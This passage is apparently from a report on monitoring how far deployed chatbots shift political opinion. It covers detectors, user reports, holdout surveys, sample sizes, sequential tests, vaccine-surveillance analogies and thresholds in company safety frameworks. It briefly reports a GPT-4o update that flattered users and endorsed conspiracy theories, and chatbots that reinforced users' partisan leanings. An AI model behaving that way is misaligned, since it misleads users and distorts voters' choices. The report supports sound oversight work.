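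Detectors also miss some AI-written pages and wrongly flag some human-written ones. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human-written pages and catches a share *s* of AI-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages is (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*). Suppose it flags 10 per cent of all pages and catches 90 per cent of AI-written ones. The true share is then 10.1 per cent if it wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written pages, but 5.9 per cent if it wrongly flags 5 per cent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found a higher rate of false alarms on real web pages than the 1 per cent its detectors produced on benchmark texts. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. The estimate of *s* for one detector fell from 90 to 72.5 per cent when the researchers removed some of the test texts.

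A campaign can rewrite AI-generated text until a detector misses it. Even a perfect detector would not necessarily show which company's model generated a page, and it could not show who read the page or whether they believed it.

Another approach is to look in human speech for words that AI systems overuse, since speakers cannot paste in AI text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in most such words in unscripted English, but could not firmly attribute it to AI without an estimate of how usage would have changed in AI's absence. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, constructed such an estimate from 737,083 hours of podcasts. For a word like "delve", they built a synthetic control, which is a mixture of other words whose combined use had followed the same path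 before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than its control in conversational podcasts on science and technology (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63).

In one experiment, 496 people played a short picture game with a chatbot. When they later described new pictures without it, they used a word 58 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used a synonym.

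This is good evidence that a chatbot can change how people speak, but the conditions were unusually favourable. For about 18 months, one model with a distinctive vocabulary dominated the market. Then OpenAI released a newer model for free, people began to recognize "delve" as a sign of AI, and use of the word in the same podcasts fell to 15 per cent below the control. A developer tracking only "delve" would have concluded that AI's influence on speech had ended, although "boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common. A developer could also train a model to avoid such words without making it less persuasive.

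### User reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which people report bad experiences with an AI product, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The proposal is modelled partly on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, where an unusually high number of heart inflammation cases after vaccination leads to an investigation, although a single case proves little. Users' family and friends could also submit reports.

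Reports work fastest when a fault is obvious. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users and endorse conspiracy theories. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week.

Gradual changes take longer to find. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy or feeling attached to it began increasing soon after GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024. The researchers then ran a monitoring program on the posts in date order, as if they were just arriving. The program raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after the release but about six months before GPT-4o's behaviour became a public controversy.

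The researchers had hindsight when they chose therapy as a subject to watch. The alert also depended on how the program sorted the posts. The program never raised an alert when it used categories learned from the forum's first 16 weeks.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. In a usage study that Dai and colleagues cite, only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or other social or emotional subjects. But emotional attachment or therapy featured in at least 30.5 per cent of the forum's complaints about GPT-5 in the week after it replaced GPT-4o, when people who cared about the old model had a strong reason to post.

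Persuasion is especially hard to detect through user reports. Someone who notices a side effect can report it, but someone whom a chatbot has persuaded may simply think they have learned something. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a system has little influence. A high number can also mislead, since partisans could organize complaints about any answer they dislike. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also warn that a developer running its own reporting system could ignore the findings or keep them private.

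### Surveys and panels

A single survey shows what people think at one moment, while in a panel the same people answer the same questions repeatedly. Many surveys about AI and elections cover only use and trust. In a National Conference on Citizenship survey reported by AFP, for example, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look up election information. This helps to estimate how many people a chatbot might influence, but not how strongly it influences them.

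Long-term panels are feasible, as the late follow-up in the persuasion experiments showed. Dai and colleagues also cite a 2025 randomized study that followed chatbot users over time, though it measured psychological and social effects rather than political opinions.

The main source of error in a panel of ordinary users is that people choose whether to use a chatbot. In the invented referendum example, the chatbot makes users who discuss the referendum 1.2 points more favourable to "yes" a month later. Suppose these users are also younger than other people, and that the news moves young people 2 points towards "yes" over the same month. A panel that compares them with non-users will show a shift of 3.2 points, above the harm limit of 3.0, although the chatbot caused only 1.2 of it. Surveying everyone beforehand corrects for differences in their initial views, but not for differences in how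 those views would have changed without the chatbot.

Panels are also open to manipulation. Registering the question stops the developer from picking a convenient one, but outsiders can still join an online panel under fake identities and have a language model answer the questions. Recruiting panelists by post or telephone makes this harder.

### Separating the system from everything else

Political events can move all of these signals without any change in the AI. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity was less than 0.5 per cent of use, but rose to just over 1 per cent in the weeks before the American election. A trigger set to fire when that share doubled would have fired because of the approaching election. Zu found that after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner, American users' political messages became more opinionated,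 emotional and ideologically extreme, while the share of conversations about politics hardly changed. Users in other countries showed no comparable shift.

Comparing users with a holdout group that doesn't get the new system separates the system's influence from that of such events, which affect both groups alike. The comparison assumes that holdout users don't get the system some other way, such as through a second account, and that people in both groups are equally willing to answer the survey. Holdout users may also use rival chatbots. In NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*, a software executive in Nashville describes checking one chatbot's answers against another's. If holdout users turn to a rival that makes the same arguments, the survey will show no difference between the groups, even if chatbots together have changed opinion a lot.

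In a staggered release, some regions or groups get the system earlier than others. The developer can estimate the system's effect by subtracting the change in the later groups from the change in the earlier ones over the same weeks. This assumes that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that nobody reacts in advance. The Free Systems analysis used this method to measure how elections affect usage. In eight states with primary elections in May, the political share of Claude conversations rose from about 0.4 per cent in April to 0.5 in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. The analysis attributes a rise of about 20 per cent to the primaries. As a check, it repeated the calculation for all 210 topics in the data, and only two rose more than politics. But Google searches about the primaries had already increased in the eight states in April, so April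 was an imperfect baseline and the true effect was probably larger.

A developer can also compare the periods before and after a new version replaces the old one. Anthropic chose METR's sample of conversations from both sides of a model release to allow this comparison. The method is easy to run because nobody has to go without the new version, but it assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, which is implausible during a campaign. Like a holdout group that keeps the old chatbot, it also measures only what the new version adds.

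A chatbot's answers can change even when the model doesn't, because many chatbots search the web. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center describes how campaigns write pages for chatbots to find and repeat. He says an answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". A holdout experiment would count the effect of those pages as part of the system's influence. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit harm, but the developer could not attribute the effect to the model alone.

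### Influence on people who never used the system

The holdout design also assumes that one person's use of the chatbot does not affect anyone else. Spillover breaks this assumption, because holdout users talk to people who have the chatbot.

In the referendum example, the direct effect averages 0.036 points across all adults, and the simulation estimates that spillover could raise this to 0.144. Suppose the true figure is at the top of that range and the extra 0.108 points reach everyone equally, including the holdout group. (The holdout group is small enough not to change these figures.)

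| Shift after a month (points) | No spillover | Spillover at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Users who discussed the referendum | 1.2 | 1.308 |
| Equally interested holdout users | 0 | 0.108 |
| Difference that the survey measures | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average among all adults | 0.036 | 0.144 |

The survey measures a difference of 1.2 between the groups in both cases, although the total influence is four times as large in the second. Spillover raises both groups by the same amount, so it cancels out when the developer subtracts one from the other. A larger sample would measure the difference more precisely but still wouldn't reveal the spillover.

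In practice, spillover is unlikely to affect both groups equally. People who have already heard the chatbot's arguments may learn less from their friends than holdout users do. The difference between the groups would then fall below 1.2, and the spillover would make the chatbot seem less influential than it is.

Monitoring with a holdout group therefore misses spillover, just as experiments on individuals do, and the simulation was meant to fill that gap. The registered prediction of 0.6 to 2.0 points could come true even if the simulation's estimate of spillover were wrong by a factor of four. A result in that range would support the simulation's inputs, but not its account of how opinions spread.

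To measure spillover to people who don't use the chatbot, the developer could release it in some randomly chosen regions and not in others, then survey all adults in both, including non-users. In a third set of regions, the developer could give the chatbot to only half of the people who want it. Comparing people without the chatbot in this third set with similar people in the regions where it wasn't released would isolate the spillover.

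This takes far more people, for two reasons. First, the effect is now at most 0.144 points instead of 1.2, and the sample needed for the same statistical power grows with the square of that ratio, so it must be about 70 times larger. Second, people in the same region share local news and an economy, so their answers are correlated. If the correlation between two people's answers is *ρ* and the developer surveys *m* people in each region, it needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many people as it would with independent answers. With 1,000 people per region and a correlation of only 0.02, this multiplies the sample by another 21. Surveying people before the release as well would reduce both factors, but the experiment would still be expensive.

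Influence can also spread between regions, because people have friends elsewhere and a claim that starts with a chatbot can reach the national news. This comparison also can't detect influence that reaches every region equally.

Yakura and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing words instead of people. Their method works even if ChatGPT has influenced every speaker, as long as some words are unaffected, so their estimate includes speakers who picked up "delve" from other people. They avoided control words with similar meanings because ChatGPT might have affected those too. A developer could similarly compare opinions on the referendum with opinions on subjects that the chatbot rarely discusses. But news moves opinions on different subjects by different amounts, and those differences could easily hide a shift of a tenth of a point.

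### The 2026 midterms

Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, researchers and journalists collected a lot of information about chatbots and voters, but most of it did not measure influence.

Some campaigns had outside firms run chatbots that texted with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. Another, Convos.ai, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work for the campaign).

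The software infers the score from the conversation, so it is not a direct measure of opinion. Only people who reply are scored, and they made up about 1.7 per cent of those contacted by one candidate in West Virginia. A rising score could mean that the voter has changed their mind, is being polite or has revealed more of what they already thought. The firms could measure their influence much better by choosing at random which voters to text and having an independent company survey both those who were texted and those who were not.

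Outside groups audited the accuracy of general chatbots. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, tested seven and found that 13.9 per cent of their answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, according to NPR. Across all its questions, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error. Forum AI, a start-up, tested eight models and found errors in almost 40 per cent of answers, according to AFP. Different questions and definitions of an error could explain much of the gap. Results also go out of date quickly. NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, found that three AI tools repeated a false allegation about a Senate candidate. When AFP tested the tools after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, they cited the fact-checkers.

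These audits can catch errors that an opinion survey would miss, such as a wrong deadline that may lead a voter to lose their vote. But they did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. In the persuasion experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A chatbot could sway voters with only true facts by choosing ones that favoured one side.

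Some influence might not show up in average opinions either. When NPR's reporters posed as liberal and conservative voters and pressed five chatbots for recommendations, four gave each reporter a list of candidates who fit the politics of the voter they were playing. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may reinforce people's existing leanings and leave them more confident. If both sides become more certain, the average stays the same, so a developer would also have to measure how far apart people are and how sure they feel.

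### What the developer cannot see

Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had run part of its audit through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to a model and receive its replies. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the API, but the nonprofit found comparable results on the website.

APIs cause a larger problem for monitoring. If a campaign firm builds its chatbot on a developer's model, the developer can analyse only the text that passes through its servers, and only if its contract with the firm allows this. It usually doesn't know who the voter is, what else the campaign has sent them or what they think afterwards. The firm and the campaign may know all of this, but have no duty to share it. Anthropic's pilot excluded API customers, and OpenAI's figures for early 2026 covered only consumer plans, so a campaign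 chatbot built on either company's API would not appear in those data.

When people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers, the developer receives no conversations and no count of users. It can't create a holdout group, and it may not know how others have modified the model. The remaining signals are public text, public complaints and surveys, none of which reliably identifies the model responsible. A safety case based on monitoring can therefore cover only the developer's own products, or customers who agree to report usage and run holdout experiments themselves.

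### Privacy and consent

The most informative record of influence would combine what each person told the chatbot, what it answered and how the person's opinions then changed. That record would also reveal people's political views and which arguments persuade them.

Anthropic designs its published data so that nobody can single out a person, match them to outside records or infer anything specific about them. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users in the pilot's results and failed. But this protection also removes information needed to study influence. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, so researchers can't follow the same people over time. Minimum group sizes also hide smaller places. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, but only eight had enough political conversations to appear in the published data for both months.

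A developer could instead invite users to join a panel. An independent survey company would keep the link between accounts and answers, and give the developer only the average for each group. If the volunteers who get the new chatbot are chosen at random, comparing them with the other volunteers is fair. But volunteers may differ from other users, so the result may not apply to people who would never volunteer.

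Campaign chatbots show what can go wrong without such a separation. A partner at Vector Political told CBS News about a woman who confided in one of its chatbots about her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. The chatbot had told her it was a digital assistant, but the partner was watching the conversation live. Campaigns also use the scores to decide whom to contact again. A developer's monitoring data would be just as useful for targeting voters or training a more persuasive model, so the developer should rule out both uses before collecting any data.

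Regional experiments raise a harder question of consent, because they measure effects on people who never agreed to take part and can't opt out of being influenced by their neighbours. If the chatbot changes votes, the experiment will have influenced the result in some regions but not others. A developer could avoid this by studying a subject that nobody is about to vote on, but people may discuss such a subject less and change their minds about it more easily than they would during a referendum campaign.

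## How are thresholds set, and how small a shift can they detect?

A developer that monitors its chatbot needs one threshold for excessive influence and another for a wrong forecast. In the referendum example, the developer can check the influence on users who discussed the vote with the chatbot by surveying several thousand people per group, but the predicted effect on the whole electorate is too small for any realistic survey to detect. Somebody has to decide before release how much influence is tolerable, which is a value judgement.

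### Two triggers

A harm trigger fires when the measured influence is above the tolerable level. A model-error trigger fires when the measurement is above or below the predicted range, even if there is no sign of harm. In the referendum example, the predicted range is 0.6 to 2.0 points and the tolerable level is 3.0.

| Harm trigger | Model-error trigger | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | Average shift of 1.3 points | The forecast for these users held, but the simulation may still be wrong about spillover |
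| Silent | Fired | Average shift of 0.2 or 2.4 points | Influence looks tolerable, but the simulation or the survey is wrong |
| Fired | Fired | Average shift of 3.4 points | Influence is too high, and the simulation that missed this is a poor guide to what would reduce it |
| Fired | Silent | Average shift of 1.3 points, but 3.5 among voters under 25 | The average is as predicted, but a group with its own limit and no forecast has exceeded that limit |

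The last combination can't occur with the average alone, because the harm limit is above the predicted range.

A shift of only 0.2 points means that either the simulation was wrong or something, such as a rival chatbot or spillover, has narrowed the gap between users and the holdout group. With a model-error trigger, the developer has to find out which, even though a small shift may look like good news.

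Makers of self-driving vehicles already do something similar. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to link claims in the safety case to measurements that have thresholds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that crossing a threshold means the claim is false, but staying within it doesn't prove the claim true, because the measurement may miss some failures. The standard separates leading indicators, which give a warning before harm occurs, from lagging indicators, which record harm afterwards. It also recommends comparing predictions from the leading indicators with later results from the lagging ones, which is close to a model-error trigger.

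For the chatbot, the shift in opinion right after a conversation is a leading indicator and the shift a month later is a lagging one. Ratiu and colleagues also propose an alarm for when a high-level claim fails without any warning from the indicators below it. If the shift a month later exceeded the limit while the immediate shift and the number of conversations were as predicted, this alarm would go off, and the developer would know it had been monitoring the wrong things.

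### How many people a survey needs

To compare the average answers of two groups of equal size, a developer needs approximately this many people in each:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*²/*δ*²

Here *δ* is the difference the survey should detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's answers. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to a statistical power of 80 per cent. If *σ* is 25 points, the formula becomes 9,800/*δ*², so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

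| What the survey has to detect | Difference (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Any effect on users who discussed the referendum | 1.2 | 6,800 |
| Whether their shift is 3.0 instead of 1.2 | 1.8 | 3,000 |
| Any effect on all users | 0.12 | 680,000 |
| Any effect on all adults, without spillover | 0.036 | 7.6 million |

An ordinary national poll has about 1,000 respondents. Two such polls, one before release and one after, can reliably detect a change of 3.1 points, which is more than 20 times the highest forecast for the population, 0.144 points. To detect a shift of 0.036 points, the developer would have to question 15 million people, or three in ten of the country's adults.

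The thresholds therefore have to apply to people who discussed the referendum with the chatbot. The developer can estimate the direct effect on the country without a national poll by counting these people in its own records and multiplying that number by their average shift. This does not test whether the effect spills over to everyone else.

The number of people who discuss the referendum needs its own trigger. If it were 15 million instead of 1.5 million, the total effect would be ten times as large, but the average shift per person could still be below 3.0.

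Even 6,800 people per group may be hard to find. If one holdout user in ten is interested enough in the referendum to be a fair comparison, and one in five of those answers the survey, the developer needs 340,000 holdout users, about 2 per cent of its 15 million. Comparing all users with the whole holdout group would avoid judging who is interested, but the average effect would be a tenth as large. The sample would then have to be 100 times larger, and the developer would have to keep the new chatbot from 3.4 million users.

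Surveying the same people before and after release reduces the sample needed. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64 per cent of the variance, and the number of people needed per group falls from 6,800 to 2,450. The population forecast would still require 2.7 million people per group after the same adjustment.

The developer also has to choose the value at which each trigger fires. It should set the harm trigger below the harm limit of 3.0 points, because if the real shift is exactly 3.0, survey error will push half of all estimates below the limit. With 3,000 people per group, a trigger at 2.46 points would fire 80 per cent of the time if the real shift were 3.0, and 2.5 per cent of the time if it were 1.2.

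That sample is too small for the model-error trigger. If the real shift is 1.2, as predicted, the estimate will still fall outside the range of 0.6 to 2.0 about 28 per cent of the time. With 20,000 people per group, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time. Checking whether the forecast was right can therefore take a much larger survey than checking whether the limit has been exceeded.

### Looking every week

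These calculations assume that the developer checks the results once, but monitoring usually means checking every week. If each of 52 independent weekly tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. If the developer instead tests all the answers collected so far each week, the tests overlap and the chance falls to about a third. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness because, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out, they are valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand.

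One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the tests. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes a version in which the share used so far depends on how much of the planned information has arrived. This version assumes that old data don't change, which would be false if survey replies arrived late. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this condition the "anchoring assumption".

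Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, compares two possible values of the shift after each new batch of answers. The developer pairs each user with a holdout user and calls the difference between their answers *d*. To compare a shift of *δ*₀ with a larger one, *δ*₁, it calculates

Λ = Σ (*δ*₁ − *δ*₀)/(2*σ*²) × (*d*ᵢ − (*δ*₀ + *δ*₁)/2)

Λ rises with each answer that fits the larger shift better and falls with each that fits the smaller shift better. If the developer accepts a false-alarm rate *α* of 5 per cent and a miss rate *β* of 20 per cent, it raises the alarm when Λ reaches ln((1 − *β*)/*α*), or 2.77. It stops and accepts the smaller shift when Λ falls to ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)), or −1.56.

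With shifts of 1.2 and 3.0 and 500 pairs a week, a week with an average difference of 3.0 adds 0.65. Five such weeks would set off the alarm, while three weeks averaging 1.2 would end the test with the all-clear.

The result can depend on which two values the developer compares. If the real shift is 2.0, a test of 1.2 against 3.0 tends to give the all-clear, because 2.0 is slightly closer to 1.2, while a test of 1.2 against 2.0 tends to raise an alarm. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how American researchers had this problem when they monitored a new childhood vaccine. Testing for a 20 per cent increase in risk and testing for a doubling gave opposite answers. The statistician Martin Kulldorff then developed MaxSPRT, a version of the test that estimates the increase from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

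Wald's test is less suitable if the chatbot changes halfway through, because weeks of low readings would have to cancel out before the alarm could sound. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by never falling below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the shift estimated in week *t*, and *k* is a value between the acceptable shift and the unacceptable one. The alarm sounds when *S*ₜ exceeds a preset value *h*. Suppose *k* is 2.1, *h* is 5 and the weekly estimates are 1.5, 3.3, 4.1, 2.4 and 3.9. Then *S*ₜ is 0, 1.2, 3.2, 3.5 and 5.3, so the alarm sounds in the fifth week, although no single week's estimate would have been convincing. With 500 pairs a week, these settings would give a false alarm about once every 200 weeks if the real shift is 1.2, and would take about six weeks on average to detect a shift of 3.0.

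A confidence sequence gives a range for the shift each week instead of an alarm. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals that is valid over an unlimited period. With a 95 per cent sequence, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. The developer can therefore look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. One version for *t* pairs is

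average difference ± *σ*√2 × √{[(*t* + *q*)/*t*²] × ln[(*t* + *q*)/(*qα*²)]}

The developer fixes *q* beforehand to set the sample size at which the interval is narrowest relative to an ordinary one. With *q* = 400 and 3,000 pairs, the margin is 2.0 points either way, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary interval. Reducing the margin to 1.3 requires about 2.4 times as many people. But the developer can use a single sequence for both triggers, checking whether the shift is above the limit and whether it is outside the predicted range.

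### Weekly monitoring of vaccines

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health plans that share data with public health researchers, has used such methods for about two decades. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) covers the first six months of COVID-19 vaccination and 11.8 million doses. Researchers checked for 23 serious outcomes every week. On each calendar day, they compared people who were within three weeks of a dose with people who had received theirs three to six weeks earlier, so that outside events would affect both groups alike.

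The researchers required a *p*-value below 0.0048 to keep the chance of a false alarm for each outcome below 5 per cent over two years. Dividing 5 per cent equally among 104 weekly tests would have given 0.00048, which is too strict for tests that share most of their data. No outcome reached the threshold. The rate of heart attacks, for example, was 1.02 times the rate in the comparison group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.18. The intervals were wide for many rarer outcomes, so the lack of an alarm was weaker evidence of safety for those outcomes.

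The statistics protect only against false alarms caused by chance. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports ten alarms in three years of monitoring five vaccines. Nine were false, for reasons that included poor estimates of the normal rate, changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses and unsuitable comparison groups. The tenth led to a change in national policy. It was probably the case Davis describes, in which a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections.

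A developer should expect at least as many false alarms, since survey answers about a referendum are harder to interpret than a diagnosis. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) also monitored an intestinal condition that vaccines are not thought to cause, and it raised no alarm. A developer could run a similar check by including a survey question on a subject that users never discuss with the chatbot. If the answers of users and holdout users diverge on that question too, the groups were not comparable.

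### What delay costs

Vaccine researchers set up weekly monitoring partly because earlier warnings had come late. Davis recounts that over 500,000 American infants received RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, between its approval and its withdrawal in 1999. The vaccine raised the risk of a dangerous bowel obstruction more than twentyfold 3 to 14 days after vaccination.

For a chatbot, the harm from delay is the excess influence per week times the number of weeks until detection and action, as in claim 4. Suppose the real shift in the referendum example is 3.6 points, 0.6 above the limit, and another 375,000 people discuss the vote with the chatbot each week. The weekly excess is 375,000 × 0.6 = 225,000 person-points, where one person-point means one person moved by one point.

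The first survey results arrive five weeks after release, because the developer waits a month to measure the lasting effect. With 500 pairs a week, Wald's test needs three weekly batches to detect a shift of this size, so the alarm comes in week seven. If the developer takes another two weeks to act, the total excess is 225,000 × 9, or about 2 million person-points. If one vote changes for every 100 person-points, which is only a guess, that is about 20,000 votes. If the referendum is eight weeks after release, the developer will learn of the problem a week before the vote but won't fix it until a week after.

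A survey right after each conversation would be faster. It would need only about 480 people per group to distinguish the predicted immediate shift of 3 points from the 7.5 points that correspond to the harm limit, so the developer could run it in the first week. But the early survey assumes that 40 per cent of the shift lasts. If 80 per cent lasts, an immediate shift of 4.5 points leaves 3.6 points after a month, which is above the harm limit, and the early survey would show nothing unusual. The developer therefore needs both surveys.

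The chatbot's replies can be checked even sooner. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) proposes a sequential test of whether a model's behaviour has changed by more than a chosen tolerance, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The test could show whether an update had made the chatbot take sides more often, but not whether users were persuaded.

Releasing the chatbot to a tenth of users at first would reduce the weekly excess to a tenth but still leave 37,500 new people a week to survey, far more than the 500 the test uses. In this example, a small release would hardly weaken the monitoring of direct effects, so it is the protection against delay with the smallest downside.

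### Who decides how much is too much

None of these methods produces the limit of 3.0 points. A survey can show that a chatbot moved its users by 2 points, but whether that is too much depends on what is at stake and who bears the risk. Jeong and colleagues made a similar judgement about vaccines. They tested whether the risk of each condition exceeded a tolerated level, which they set according to the condition's severity and how common it normally was.

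Even the usual error rates contain a value judgement. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 80 per cent power, the developer accepts a 20 per cent chance of missing a real effect, four times its chance of a false alarm. Researchers follow this convention because they worry most about claiming an effect that isn't there. A developer testing for harm might reasonably reverse the two rates. It would then need about 3,300 people per group instead of 3,000 to tell 3.0 from 1.2, so the larger sample is not a good reason to keep the convention.

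Developers currently set these thresholds themselves. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of harmful manipulation with 610 participants and concludes that the results "did not near alert thresholds". The report doesn't give a number for the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the results came to it. The study also found no significant difference from the previous model, but it could have missed a small one. For example, on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a comparison of two groups of 400 people would reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

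Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that the company's assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also allows Google to raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if Google considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Raising the threshold may be sensible when an early-warning test turns out to be too sensitive. But a harm limit should stay fixed until the registered time window closes, because it no longer restricts anything if the developer can move it after seeing the survey.

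People also disagree about whether accurate persuasion should count towards the limit. Suppose most voters overestimate the cost of the proposal, and support rises by 4 points after the chatbot corrects them. The harm trigger fires, although the users are better informed. Counting this as harm would give the developer a reason to make its chatbot less informative. It would also hold the chatbot to a stricter standard than a newspaper, which nobody would withdraw for changing readers' minds with facts.

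However, one-sided facts can mislead. Some people would also object if one company influenced millions of voters in the same direction, even if every statement were accurate and balanced. People disagree about whether the harm lies in false beliefs and manipulative methods or in one company having so much influence. Google distinguishes between harm done by manipulative methods and harm in the outcome, and its framework focuses on the outcome. Under that approach, honest methods alone would not make a large shift acceptable.

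A developer could set a low limit for influence through false or manipulative replies and a higher limit for influence of any kind. The higher limit is easier to check, because a survey can show that people changed their minds but not which replies changed them. To check the lower limit, the developer would have to give randomly chosen users a version of the chatbot with the false or manipulative replies corrected, and compare them with the other users.

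The developer shouldn't set the limit alone, because it profits from a high one. A government that is campaigning in the referendum would also be an awkward choice. An independent electoral commission would have less at stake, but it may not know enough about chatbots and would need the developer's data. Dai and colleagues argue that the public should have a say after release as well, because democratic consent is continuous and people must be able to withdraw it. Whoever sets the limit should do so before anyone knows which side the chatbot helps, because after that each side has a reason to call the shift tolerable or harmful depending on whether it gained or lost.

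## Who acts when a threshold is crossed, and what do current rules require?

When monitoring shows that a chatbot has too much influence, the developer decides whether to investigate, restrict a use, bring back an earlier model or withdraw the product. None of the rules discussed below limits how far a chatbot may move opinions, or prescribes a response if it moves them too far. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the strictest of them. Companies that sign it must state before release what would undermine their safety argument, and since August 2026 the Commission has had powers to enforce the law behind the code.

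### Four responses

| Response | Example before the referendum | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Analysts check the survey, the comparison group and a sample of conversations | All of the influence, until they finish |
| Restrict a use | The chatbot explains the proposal but declines to recommend a vote | Influence through the explanations |
| Return to the earlier model | Every user gets the old chatbot back | Whatever influence the old chatbot had |
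| Withdraw | Nobody can use the chatbot | The effect on people who have already used it, and the influence of any rival they turn to |

If a model-error trigger fires without any sign of harm, the developer can stop adding users while it investigates. A harm trigger needs a faster response, but the alarm may be false, as nine out of ten were in the vaccine monitoring described earlier. A sensible plan would therefore impose a minor, reversible restriction automatically and leave withdrawal until analysts have checked the data. If every alarm meant withdrawal, the developer would have a strong reason to explain alarms away.

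Restrictions can also fail. In the experiments, the chatbots persuaded people mostly through factual claims, so a chatbot that explains but never recommends might be nearly as influential as before. The developer would have to measure the shift again to find out. A chatbot that refused every question about the referendum would have less influence, but it would also stop correcting voters' mistakes.

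Acting quickly after an alarm prevents little of the excess influence if the alarm comes late. In the referendum example, the alarm comes seven weeks after release and the vote is a week later. If the developer restricted the chatbot two days after the alarm, people would already have used the unrestricted version for 51 of the 56 days between release and the vote, so the restriction would prevent only about 9 per cent of the excess influence. Faster detection or a smaller first release would prevent much more of it.

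### Making the commitment credible

A developer that has promised to restrict its own product will lose money by keeping the promise, and the evidence for the restriction may be a disputed survey. Four conditions make the developer more likely to keep its promise.

When a threshold is crossed, a named person or committee needs the authority to restrict the product without the agreement of the people who sell it. They also need a deadline, preferably with a default restriction that takes effect if nobody has decided by then. Outsiders need to see the data, which the developer could arrange by having the survey company send each result to the developer and a regulator at the same time. The developer must not move the threshold after seeing the result. If it finds a real mistake, such as a badly translated question, an outsider should approve the correction and the developer should publish both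 the original and corrected results.

These conditions were rare in the twelve company frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed in December 2025. The review scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 per cent. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on whether to develop or release a model. But nine scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring new kinds of risk after release, and eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. None promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. One company, xAI, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which does not commit it to act.

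The scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more than its framework commits it to. But outsiders cannot count on actions it has not promised.

### Triggers in other fields

For decades, planners in other fields have prepared responses in case their forecasts fail. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for the US Army in which planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then choose "signposts", events or measurements that would show an assumption is failing. In 2001, Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave added triggers, the values of a signpost at which planners take an action they have already prepared. The most drastic action is to reassess the whole plan, which may also be the right response to a model-error trigger.

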